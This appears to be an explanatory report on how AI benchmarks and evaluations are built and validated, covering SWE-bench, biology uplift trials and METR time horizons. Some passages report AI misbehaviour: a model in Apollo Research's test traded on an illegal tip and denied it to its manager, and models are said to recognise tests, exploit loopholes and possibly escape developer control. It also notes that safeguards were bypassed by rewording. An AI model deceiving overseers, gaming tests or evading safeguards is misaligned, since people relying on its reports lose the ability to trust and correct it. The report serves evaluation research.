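# Building benchmarks for AI models and assessing the risks of systems not yet built

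## What AI benchmarks are and why governments want them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to answer questions, write software and do other text-based work. Benchmarks are one kind of evaluation, which is any structured test of a model. Other evaluations include experts spending days trying to get a chatbot to produce dangerous output, and researchers comparing how well people do a task with and without AI help.

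The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written for governments, points out that companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on evaluations, and that benchmarks vary widely in quality. Those decisions mostly concern frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time. A model soon loses that status as more capable ones appear.

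### A question and an agent task

The simplest benchmarks are lists of questions. Here is an item invented for illustration, in the style of a biology test:

> A scientist runs PCR, a method for copying DNA, on several samples and on a control tube that should contain no DNA. The control tube yields copied DNA anyway. What is the most likely cause? (A) DNA contaminated one of the reagents. (B) The copying enzyme was inactive. (C) The machine ran too few cycles. (D) The samples contained too little DNA.

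The answer is A. A script compares the model's letter with the answer key, gives one point or none, and reports the percentage of correct answers. With four options, guessing earns about 25%, so 30% is a poor score.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but open questions give a fuller picture of what a model understands, according to *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen wrote it for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. An open version of the item above would ask what the scientist should do next. The marker would then need a rubric, which might give one point each for suspecting contamination, switching to fresh reagents and repeating the control. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, subject experts write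 its rubrics, a language model applies them, and AISI calibrates this automatic grader using marks from human experts.

A percentage score also needs a point of comparison. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on the Institute's own biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. A model that answers half of the questions in either subject correctly therefore scores higher than these specialists.

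Other benchmarks test agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Software called a scaffold gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Typically, the scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a command. The scaffold runs the command and sends back the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

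*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks, now often used as agent tasks, drawn from problems that users had reported in 12 open-source software projects. In one, a user had reported that Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, wrongly formatted a section headed "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on. The model receives the user's report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to write a patch, a file that lists which lines to change.

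The benchmark scores a patch by running the project's own tests on the patched code. At least one of these tests failed before the human developers fixed the bug and passed afterwards, so it detects the bug. Others check that the patch has not broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if all of these tests pass, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved. On the Sphinx task, one model that Jimenez and colleagues examined edited the right function but made it behave as though the setting were always on. The patch failed a test that ran Sphinx with the setting off, so the model received no credit for the task.

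That model received the relevant files in advance and wrote its patch in one go, so it was not an agent. An agent can look for the files itself and run code before submitting. Its score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. The AI Security Institute later gave SWE-bench tasks to agents and reported that, in late 2024, the best scaffolds from outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the strongest model with a basic scaffold.

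Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often a short word or part of a longer one. The input for the Sphinx task was 1,558 lines, or 20,882 tokens. Testers usually measure a model's work in tokens and limit each attempt to a set number of them. Models split text differently, so the same text can be more tokens for one model than for another. Jimenez and colleagues found that the same text took 42% more tokens for Llama, a family of models from Meta, than for OpenAI's GPT-4.

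### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Both examples measure what a model can do when asked. Anyone worried about harm also needs to know what it does without being asked and which requests it refuses. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules, made part of this distinction. It recommended one assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities and another of how controllable the model is.

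The most familiar benchmarks test a model's abilities. In spring 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out simulated cyber-attacks.

Tests of tendency put a model in a situation and record what it does without being told what to do. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described an early case by its partner Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo's researchers had a model manage a fictional company's share portfolio. The model was told that insider trading is illegal. Messages from a supposed employee warned that the firm might go bankrupt, and a colleague then passed on an illegal tip. Nobody instructed the model to use the tip, yet it bought the shares in 70% of runs, and often denied having inside information when its manager asked. This demonstration used one toy setting, so it doesn't show how often models would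 behave this way in real deployments. More recent tests of this kind are closer to ordinary use, such as RealityTest, a benchmark published by the AI Security Institute in June 2026 that tests whether AI systems disclose their identity when users ask.

Safeguards are protections that developers add to stop misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. People test safeguards by trying to get past them. Before its first public demonstrations in November 2023, the AI Safety Institute ran such tests with the company Faculty AI. Basic changes of wording were enough to make a model help with a task that had both harmless and harmful uses.

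A tester who confuses these properties can draw the opposite of the right conclusion from a result. Suppose a model declines to answer a question about growing a dangerous virus. The refusal is a success on a safeguard test, but on an ability test it looks like ignorance, even though the model may know the answer and give it to someone who words the question differently. This is why the AI Security Institute asks developers for a "helpful only" version of a model alongside the version meant for the public.

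All three kinds of test are better at showing that a problem exists than at ruling one out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task shows a model is able to do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or instructions. They argue similarly that when a test tempts a model to misbehave, bad behaviour is informative, but good behaviour could mean that the model recognised the test. A team that tests safeguards and finds no way past them may have had too little time or access.

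### Why governments set up their own testing

In April 2023 the UK government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million in funding. That October Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the UK would establish an AI Safety Institute. The taskforce became that institute in November, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States soon had its own institute, and the two arranged joint testing. The US institute later became CAISI, the government's AI testing centre at the standards agency NIST, and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Australia also has an institute.

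The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its evaluations were to cover four areas:

- abilities that could help someone do harm, for instance in cybercrime or in chemistry and biology;
- effects on society, such as bias and manipulation;
- the strength of safeguards and security;
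- abilities and tendencies that might lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or making copies of itself.

Ministers wanted the UK's AI Safety Institute to give them early warning. According to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its first job was to prepare to test the following year's models before their launch. The institute had no power to regulate, took no responsibility for release decisions and was not meant to certify any system as safe.

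Developers were already testing their own models, but the UK government did not want to rely on their scores alone. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, objected to companies "marking their own homework" while they competed to build the best models fastest. Even without falsifying a result, a company can make its model look good by choosing which tests to run, how hard to push the model and which numbers to publish. The government also had the more practical complaints that developers' safety research followed no common standard and that, since most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, outsiders could not verify the results.

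A good independent laboratory outside government could fix much of that. National security is a stronger argument for government testing. To judge whether a model would really help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and some of that knowledge is secret. The government also held that it could not make sensible policy on a technology it did not understand, and running tests is one way for officials to learn.

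The institute's independence has been limited from the start, because it needed access to frontier systems to do its work, and in 2023 that access depended on pledges from the companies.

### Models that change and systems that do not exist yet

Basing policy on these tests poses two problems. AI models keep changing, so a test made for one generation may be misleading when applied to the next. Governments also often have to set policy for systems that don't exist yet and so can't be tested.

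SWE-bench shows how the change in models can affect a test. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, far more than any model could then take in, so Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to pick out files. In about two thirds of the tasks in the run that scored 1.96%, the search found none of the files that needed changing. When the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%, so the original score partly measured the search program. Letting an agent find the files itself makes it a different test, even though the tasks and the marking are the same, and a chart that joins the old scores to the new ones overstates how much of the rise came from the models.

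As models improve, their scores crowd together near the top of the scale. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, which weaker models could not do. Models are improving so fast that testers have little time to adjust. In late 2023, the best models finished fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they finished over 40%, and models have improved a lot since.

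Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a law based on today's test results will mostly govern models that nobody has tested. For example, some rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since made large gains by letting models compute for longer while they answer, so such rules may be based on the wrong quantity. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, since harm may come first.

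Careful measurement of present models helps governments assess future ones. It shows what models can do now, and repeating the same test on each new generation shows how fast their abilities are changing. The AI Security Institute recommends splitting hard tasks into stages and giving credit for each, so that evaluators can see a model getting closer to a worrying ability before it can complete the whole task.

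Benchmarks can only test systems that already exist. The AI Safety Institute found that accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, which supported its expectation that later models would be more capable. But that pace cannot continue, since two more years of it would give a score of 115%, and even a perfect score would not show what a model might do in a laboratory. Predicting a feared ability from a measured one therefore requires an assumption about how abilities develop.

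Forecasts from present tests rely on milder abilities appearing long enough before dangerous ones for evaluators to notice. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this assumption is safe. The gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, or one technical advance may bring both abilities at once. They conclude that evaluations cannot reliably forecast what specific abilities future models will have. This is a good reason not to treat a trend as a guarantee, though a trend can still help a government decide where to look and how soon. Testing each new model when it arrives would catch some of what the forecasts miss, provided that the danger begins only at release. A system that could escape its developer's control during training or internal use might do its damage before that test.

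## Deciding what to measure and checking that the test measures it

Evaluators can't safely find out whether a new model would help a novice make a pathogen by having a novice try, so they have to measure a safer proxy that they expect to rise and fall with the danger. They define an ability, choose tasks that test it, score the results and make a claim about the risk. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a precise number that has little to do with that risk.

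### From a worry to a claim

To test the worry that a model could help novices do harmful virology work, evaluators first have to define an ability they can observe. "Help" implies a comparison, here between a novice who has the model and a similar novice who has only a search engine. The definition also has to settle who counts as a novice, what the person must achieve, how long they have and what equipment they can use. Sensible people could choose different definitions. One might ask whether the model answers virology questions better than a virologist does, while another might ask whether people with almost no laboratory experience succeed more often with the model than without it. If the definition leaves out whatever actually stops novices, careful work later won't fix the test. Finding out what stops them requires a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a system could lead to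 a particular harm.

A benchmark's tasks are always a sample of the situations in which someone would use the ability being measured. The sample can leave out part of the ability, as when written questions don't test whether someone has steady hands. It can also test something extra, as when a model knows the biology but loses marks over a strict answer format. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that maths exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that borrows their questions won't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

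Scoring can go wrong even when the tasks are good. The AI Security Institute asks models to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, and has a language model mark them out of 10. A mark below five means the protocol is missing something essential. An automatic grader may give high marks to protocols that merely read well, so the Institute checked some protocols in a real laboratory.

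Benchmark results are easy to overstate. A score of 60% on a set of biology questions doesn't show that a model makes it easier to produce a pathogen. That conclusion also depends on the user, the laboratory and a comparison with working without the model, none of which the test included.

### What construct validity consists of

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or property that people use it to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed ways to judge tests of things they could not observe directly, such as personality. Construct validity has several parts, and a benchmark can do well on one and badly on another.

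A test has content validity if its tasks include every important part of the ability it is meant to measure. The AI Security Institute has more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. The questions broadly cover what a person can write down, but they don't test the handling of cells or equipment.

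A test's scores should also correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Discriminant validity is hard to show for language models. METR (2026), a US nonprofit that measures how well AI agents do long tasks, points out that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across subjects. A model's rank on a biology test may therefore mostly reflect how well it does on tests in general.

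Governments should care most about predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts something outside the test, such as success in a laboratory. Establishing it is expensive because someone has to measure that outcome. Many tests rely instead on face validity, which only means that they look right.

### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark builders consider any of this. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model screened them down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

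One reviewer answered a detailed questionnaire about each paper, and another sorted the answers into fixed categories. To check consistency, the team reviewed 46 of the papers twice. Agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only moderate agreement, so the percentages are approximate, especially those that depend on judgement.

| Step | What the reviewers found |
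|---|---|
| Defining the ability | 21.8% of papers gave no definition. Of the definitions that papers did give, 47.8% were contested. |
| Choosing tasks | Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For 12.3%, the builders took all their material from whatever data was easiest to get, and for another 27.0% they did so in part. |
| Scoring | 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. |
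| Making the claim | 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it should. 35.2% compared it with similar benchmarks, 32.4% with human scores and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. |

Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. The sample leaves out private question sets, like the AI Security Institute's, and benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so these percentages may not hold for tests of dangerous abilities.

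The review ends in eight recommendations, each with a checklist for builders:

1. Define the ability precisely, say what the definition excludes, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure only that ability. Test separately for skills such as following a strict format, and check any software that extracts answers.
3. Draw tasks so that they represent the whole range, check their quality, and include reworded versions, since small changes of wording can change a model's answer.
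4. When reusing an older dataset, explain what changed and compare scores on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, by checking for it and keeping some questions private.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty of the scores, and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
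8. Argue openly for the benchmark's validity, from the definition through to the final claim.

Bean and colleagues don't expect a benchmark to satisfy every item on their list, but they want its builders to explain the ones they skip. They tried the list on GSM8K, a popular set of problems, and judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics. Its builders had defined the ability and written new problems. They had also noticed that arithmetic slips could obscure a model's reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have built that into the scoring, so that every model got the same treatment. They also wanted a private set of questions, because models do noticeably worse on new problems of the same kind, probably as a result of contamination. They thought that treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general would need further argument.

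Whereas a checklist produces arguments for validity, Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to get numbers by inferring, from many models' scores on many tests, the few abilities that might explain those scores. Psychologists do this with factor analysis, which looks for hidden abilities behind the correlations between tests. Larger language models generally do better than smaller ones at almost everything, so the main "ability" that factor analysis finds is often little more than model size. Computer scientists have a rival method that compresses the scores into a few numbers and uses those to predict results on other tests, but it ignores measurement error, so quirks of particular benchmarks end up in the supposed abilities.

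Kearns combined the two in a statistical model where a language model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities produce its scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, the statistical model explained the scores more simply than factor analysis and no longer had one dominant factor that stood in for size. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the calculation better than the rival method. This approach can help show whether ten "reasoning" benchmarks measure one thing or several, but it only compares tests with each other. If every biology test leaves out laboratory work, analyzing their scores won't show how much that omission matters.

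### Biology scores and a laboratory trial

By 2025 the test results in biology looked alarming. On the AI Security Institute's biology questions, specialists got 38% right and the best models scored up to 60% higher than that, or about 61%. On questions about what to do when a biology experiment goes wrong, specialists averaged 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that. Every frontier model the Institute tested beat the specialists on these questions. Models also overtook specialists at diagnosing problems from photographs, such as one of bacterial colonies in a dish.

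The Institute also tested people, and found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus than those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from success rates, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 54%. That is still a large effect, though participants only had to write the protocol.

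Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to a laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site ran their trial between June and August 2025, recruiting 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The researchers had picked these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks.

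Participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Using harmless materials, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right supplies from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

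Before the trial began, the researchers chose as their main measure the number of people who completed cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling rings of DNA called plasmids) and virus production. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The table gives the difference between the two groups' success rates and the AI group's rate divided by the internet group's. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true values that would fit the data.

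| Task | Difference in percentage points | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure (all three core tasks) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
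| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but there are signs of a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the internet group's, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

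The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect with so few successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% on the main measure. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had beforehand surveyed superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), biosecurity experts and virologists, who also expected a sizeable gain, from 12% to 27%. With nine successes in total, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

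The finding of "no significant difference" is informative in percentage points, because the interval's upper end is 6.9 and the planners had hoped to see a gain of more than 20. It is not very informative as a ratio, since the AI might have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. Ratios matter for misuse because, if many people tried, doubling a small success rate would mean twice as many successes.

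### Why the scores and the laboratory disagreed

The age of the models doesn't explain the gap between the test scores and the trial. Scale AI, a US company, had novices do ten biology tasks entirely on a computer, some lasting up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, shows that the novices used models of the same generation as the trial's, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. Accuracy and task completion are different measures, but the fourfold gain in accuracy on a computer is much larger than the trial's uncertain 1.4-fold gain in task completion in the laboratory.

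Users don't get the full benefit of a model's ability. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory problems. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, and novices working with models scored 28%. Specialists wrote the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

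Hong and colleagues found no significant link between heavy use of the models and success at cell culture, though their estimate was imprecise. The AI Security Institute found in its own studies that novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at laboratory tasks. Neither finding establishes whether using a model more helps, because heavy users may differ from other participants in other ways.

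A popular explanation for the trial's result is tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. But the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models were frequently wrong, for instance about which DNA fragments to use. Cloning, the task that depended most on such choices, was the only one of the five at which the AI group did worse. A more specific proxy could have revealed this weakness in advance, because the AI Security Institute had found that models struggled to design a complete plasmid even while they were beating specialists on general questions.

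So a high score on biology questions overstated what a novice could do with a model in mid-2025. The trial doesn't show that models fail to help novices now, because most of the models in it date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before it ended. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice and recommended the right fragments and assembly method where the older ones had not. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's result may already be out of date.

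The trial also doesn't show that inexperience is a dependable protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. Its planners had expected cell culture to be hard because people normally need a mentor to learn it, yet 55% of the internet group managed it. But participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder.

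The trial did not include people with some training, who may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

### Choosing a test format

A laboratory trial can cost less than a question set, so cost is a weaker argument against trials than it seems. According to METR, one of whose researchers helped to run the trial, it cost $1.9 million. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology question set, $2.9 million. Time and staff are harder to find than money. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and four new frontier models came out during it.

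| Format | Cost and speed | Closeness to real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Can be expensive to write, but quick and cheap to run on each new model | Distant, with no user and no physical work |
| Agent tasks | Slower to build and run, because the model needs tools and many steps | Closer if the model would do the work itself |
| Expert probing | Minutes to days of a specialist's time for each model | Good for finding unexpected problems, but results depend on the specialist |
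| Uplift studies on a computer | Need recruits and a comparison group, but no laboratory | Include the user but not the physical work |
| Uplift studies in a laboratory | Months of preparation and weeks of sessions | Closest, though they still leave out parts of a real attempt |

An uplift study is a trial that compares people who have AI help with people who do not. Developers can run small uplift studies before a release, but these have major limitations. Reflection, the developer of a model called Beam, had novices write plans for reconstructing a virus with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the study involved no laboratory work and its result was not statistically significant. Comparing Beam with an existing model was still sensible, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what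 it would add to the models people can already use.

Agent tasks become more important as models do more of the work themselves, because a novice's poor questions matter less if an agent can plan the experiment and interpret the results. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw laboratory data, including the ambiguous images and failed experiments that benchmarks with cleaner data tend to omit. Agents already beat the typical expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory equipment, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

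Expert probing suits questions whose answers nobody could list in advance, such as whether a model's safeguards can be bypassed. In two tests six months apart, specialists working for the AI Security Institute needed 10 minutes to bypass one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to bypass another's. These times are a rough guide, since a different specialist might have taken much more or less time.

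It makes sense to start with the cheap tests. When models did worse than specialists on biology questions, companies could use the scores to help rule out serious risk. Now that models do better than specialists, higher scores add little, and evaluators need evidence from tests closer to the tasks that could cause harm. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to check the benchmarks that evaluators run on every model between trials. The 2025 trial suggests trying plasmid design first, because it looks like a better guide to laboratory success than general biology questions, though one trial is weak evidence.

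METR adds that this schedule works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can take it back, so a trial six months later is too late.

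## Building tasks that leave room for stronger models

General biology questions became less useful once models beat specialists at them. A benchmark stays useful longer if its builders include tasks well beyond today's models, but such tasks are harder to write and mark, and errors in them are harder to notice.

### Writing hard tasks with checkable answers

Experts usually have to write the hard questions, since someone who can't solve a problem can't tell whether the answer key is right. Experts from more than 100 fields wrote Humanity's Last Exam. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best systems answered about 5% of it correctly at the start of 2025 and about 25% by October. Scores on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, went from about 10% to 25%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctorate-level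 science questions, the best models already scored about 75% in December 2024, so they had much less room to improve.

A task can be very hard to do and still easy to check. In one of METR's tasks, an agent has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without losing any of its functions. This would take a person about eight hours, but a script can time the new version and compare its output with the original's.

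The instructions need as much care as the answer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of a grader that looks for a file in a location not given in the instructions, so the test measures guesswork. Builders may spot a fault like this on an easy task, because good models fail it unexpectedly, but when every model fails a task, they can't tell whether it is faulty or just difficult. At least one person should therefore have solved the task with the same instructions and tools as the model.

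Builders can also use tasks with no maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test that METR based on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six models an already fast version and up to $10,000 per run to improve it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. A pass mark of 5% would have hidden this difference, because all four would have failed. To compare costs, METR estimated very roughly that people spend $2,500 for each 1% gain.

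Keeping tasks private guards against contamination, but it limits how many tasks a team can have. The start-up AfterQuery describes this trade-off in IDE-Bench, a coding benchmark. Its builders wrote seven of the eight code collections from scratch and never published them. As a result, it has only 80 tasks, with none on mobile apps or in languages such as Go and Rust. Private tasks can also leak during testing, so METR runs downloadable models only through hosting companies that keep no data.

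### How low the starting score should be

Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, advises building benchmarks on which the best models initially score close to zero. El Filali and Bedar put the target at 0.1% to 10%, and cite Press for the view that a benchmark is already dead if the top model starts at 80%. Press also suggests aiming for "-200%", meaning tasks so hard that models would still score zero after a threefold improvement. The top score on SWE-bench started at 1.96% in 2023 and had reached only 12.5% by May 2024. Konwinski (2024), in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, praised SWE-bench for directing research towards skills that models lacked.

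This is good advice for researchers who want a lasting target, but it suits a government institute less well. The institute needs to know how close a model is to a dangerous ability, and a score of zero can't show that. If a model fails all 100 tasks in a benchmark, its true success rate could still be 3%, since a model with that rate would fail all 100 about one time in 20. That rate could be useful to someone who can run the model hundreds of times and recognise a good result.

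Benchmark builders can easily get low scores by throwing out every question that current models answer correctly. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, accepted only questions that frontier models had failed. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, warn that this filtering biases comparisons with people, because nobody removes the questions that people find easy. Filtering also favours faulty questions, because when the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing and the question stays in. Some of the later rise in scores may mean little, since a new model may not share the particular weaknesses of the models used for filtering.

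shash42's *What does your benchmark actually measure?* argues that a low starting score is the wrong goal. Builders should instead think through all the ways to raise the score, because developers will eventually find the simplest. If a benchmark is hard mainly because of an odd answer format, for example, practice with the format will be enough to beat it.

Including tasks with a wide range of difficulty avoids much of this trouble. If a suite runs from tasks that every recent model passes to tasks that none can pass, each new model will start to fail somewhere in between, and the tasks around that point will separate it from its predecessor. Press's nearly impossible tasks can then be the hardest in the suite, kept for measuring later models.

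### Human working time as a scale

A percentage score can't go above 100, and METR's time horizon is the main attempt at a scale without a fixed ceiling. It is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to complete it, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR can add longer tasks as models improve and still report the result in hours.

Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These examples show the range:

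| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write a program to do it |
| 8 hours | Make the trading program 30 times faster |

To time the tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and asked them to work as quickly as possible. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Nearly half of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks failed, and METR left out their times. Where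 it had no reliable times, it used estimates.

Each agent then attempts every task several times, because a model may pass on one run and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six, with limits on tokens and time. Every run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is a human level of performance. METR also gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones, so 20 variants of an exercise count about as much as four or five unrelated tasks.

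### Reading off the 50% and 80% horizons

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It uses the logarithm of human time, which makes the step from one hour to two the same size as the step from eight to 16. With the slope expressed per doubling of task length, as in Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the curve is:

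ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when the chance is 50%. With a larger β, the chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. The curve then predicts these success rates:

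| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

At 80% success, p / (1 − p) is 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The 80% horizon is therefore two hours halved 2.31 times, or about 24 minutes.

That fivefold drop is typical of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. But one horizon can grow much more than the other. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, more than double GPT-5's, but an 80% horizon of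 only 27 minutes. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.4. Anyone who needs dependable work should look at both horizons.

Time horizons at higher levels of reliability are difficult to measure. In the worked example, the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

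A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and individual tasks can differ widely. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with some tasks and probably not with others.

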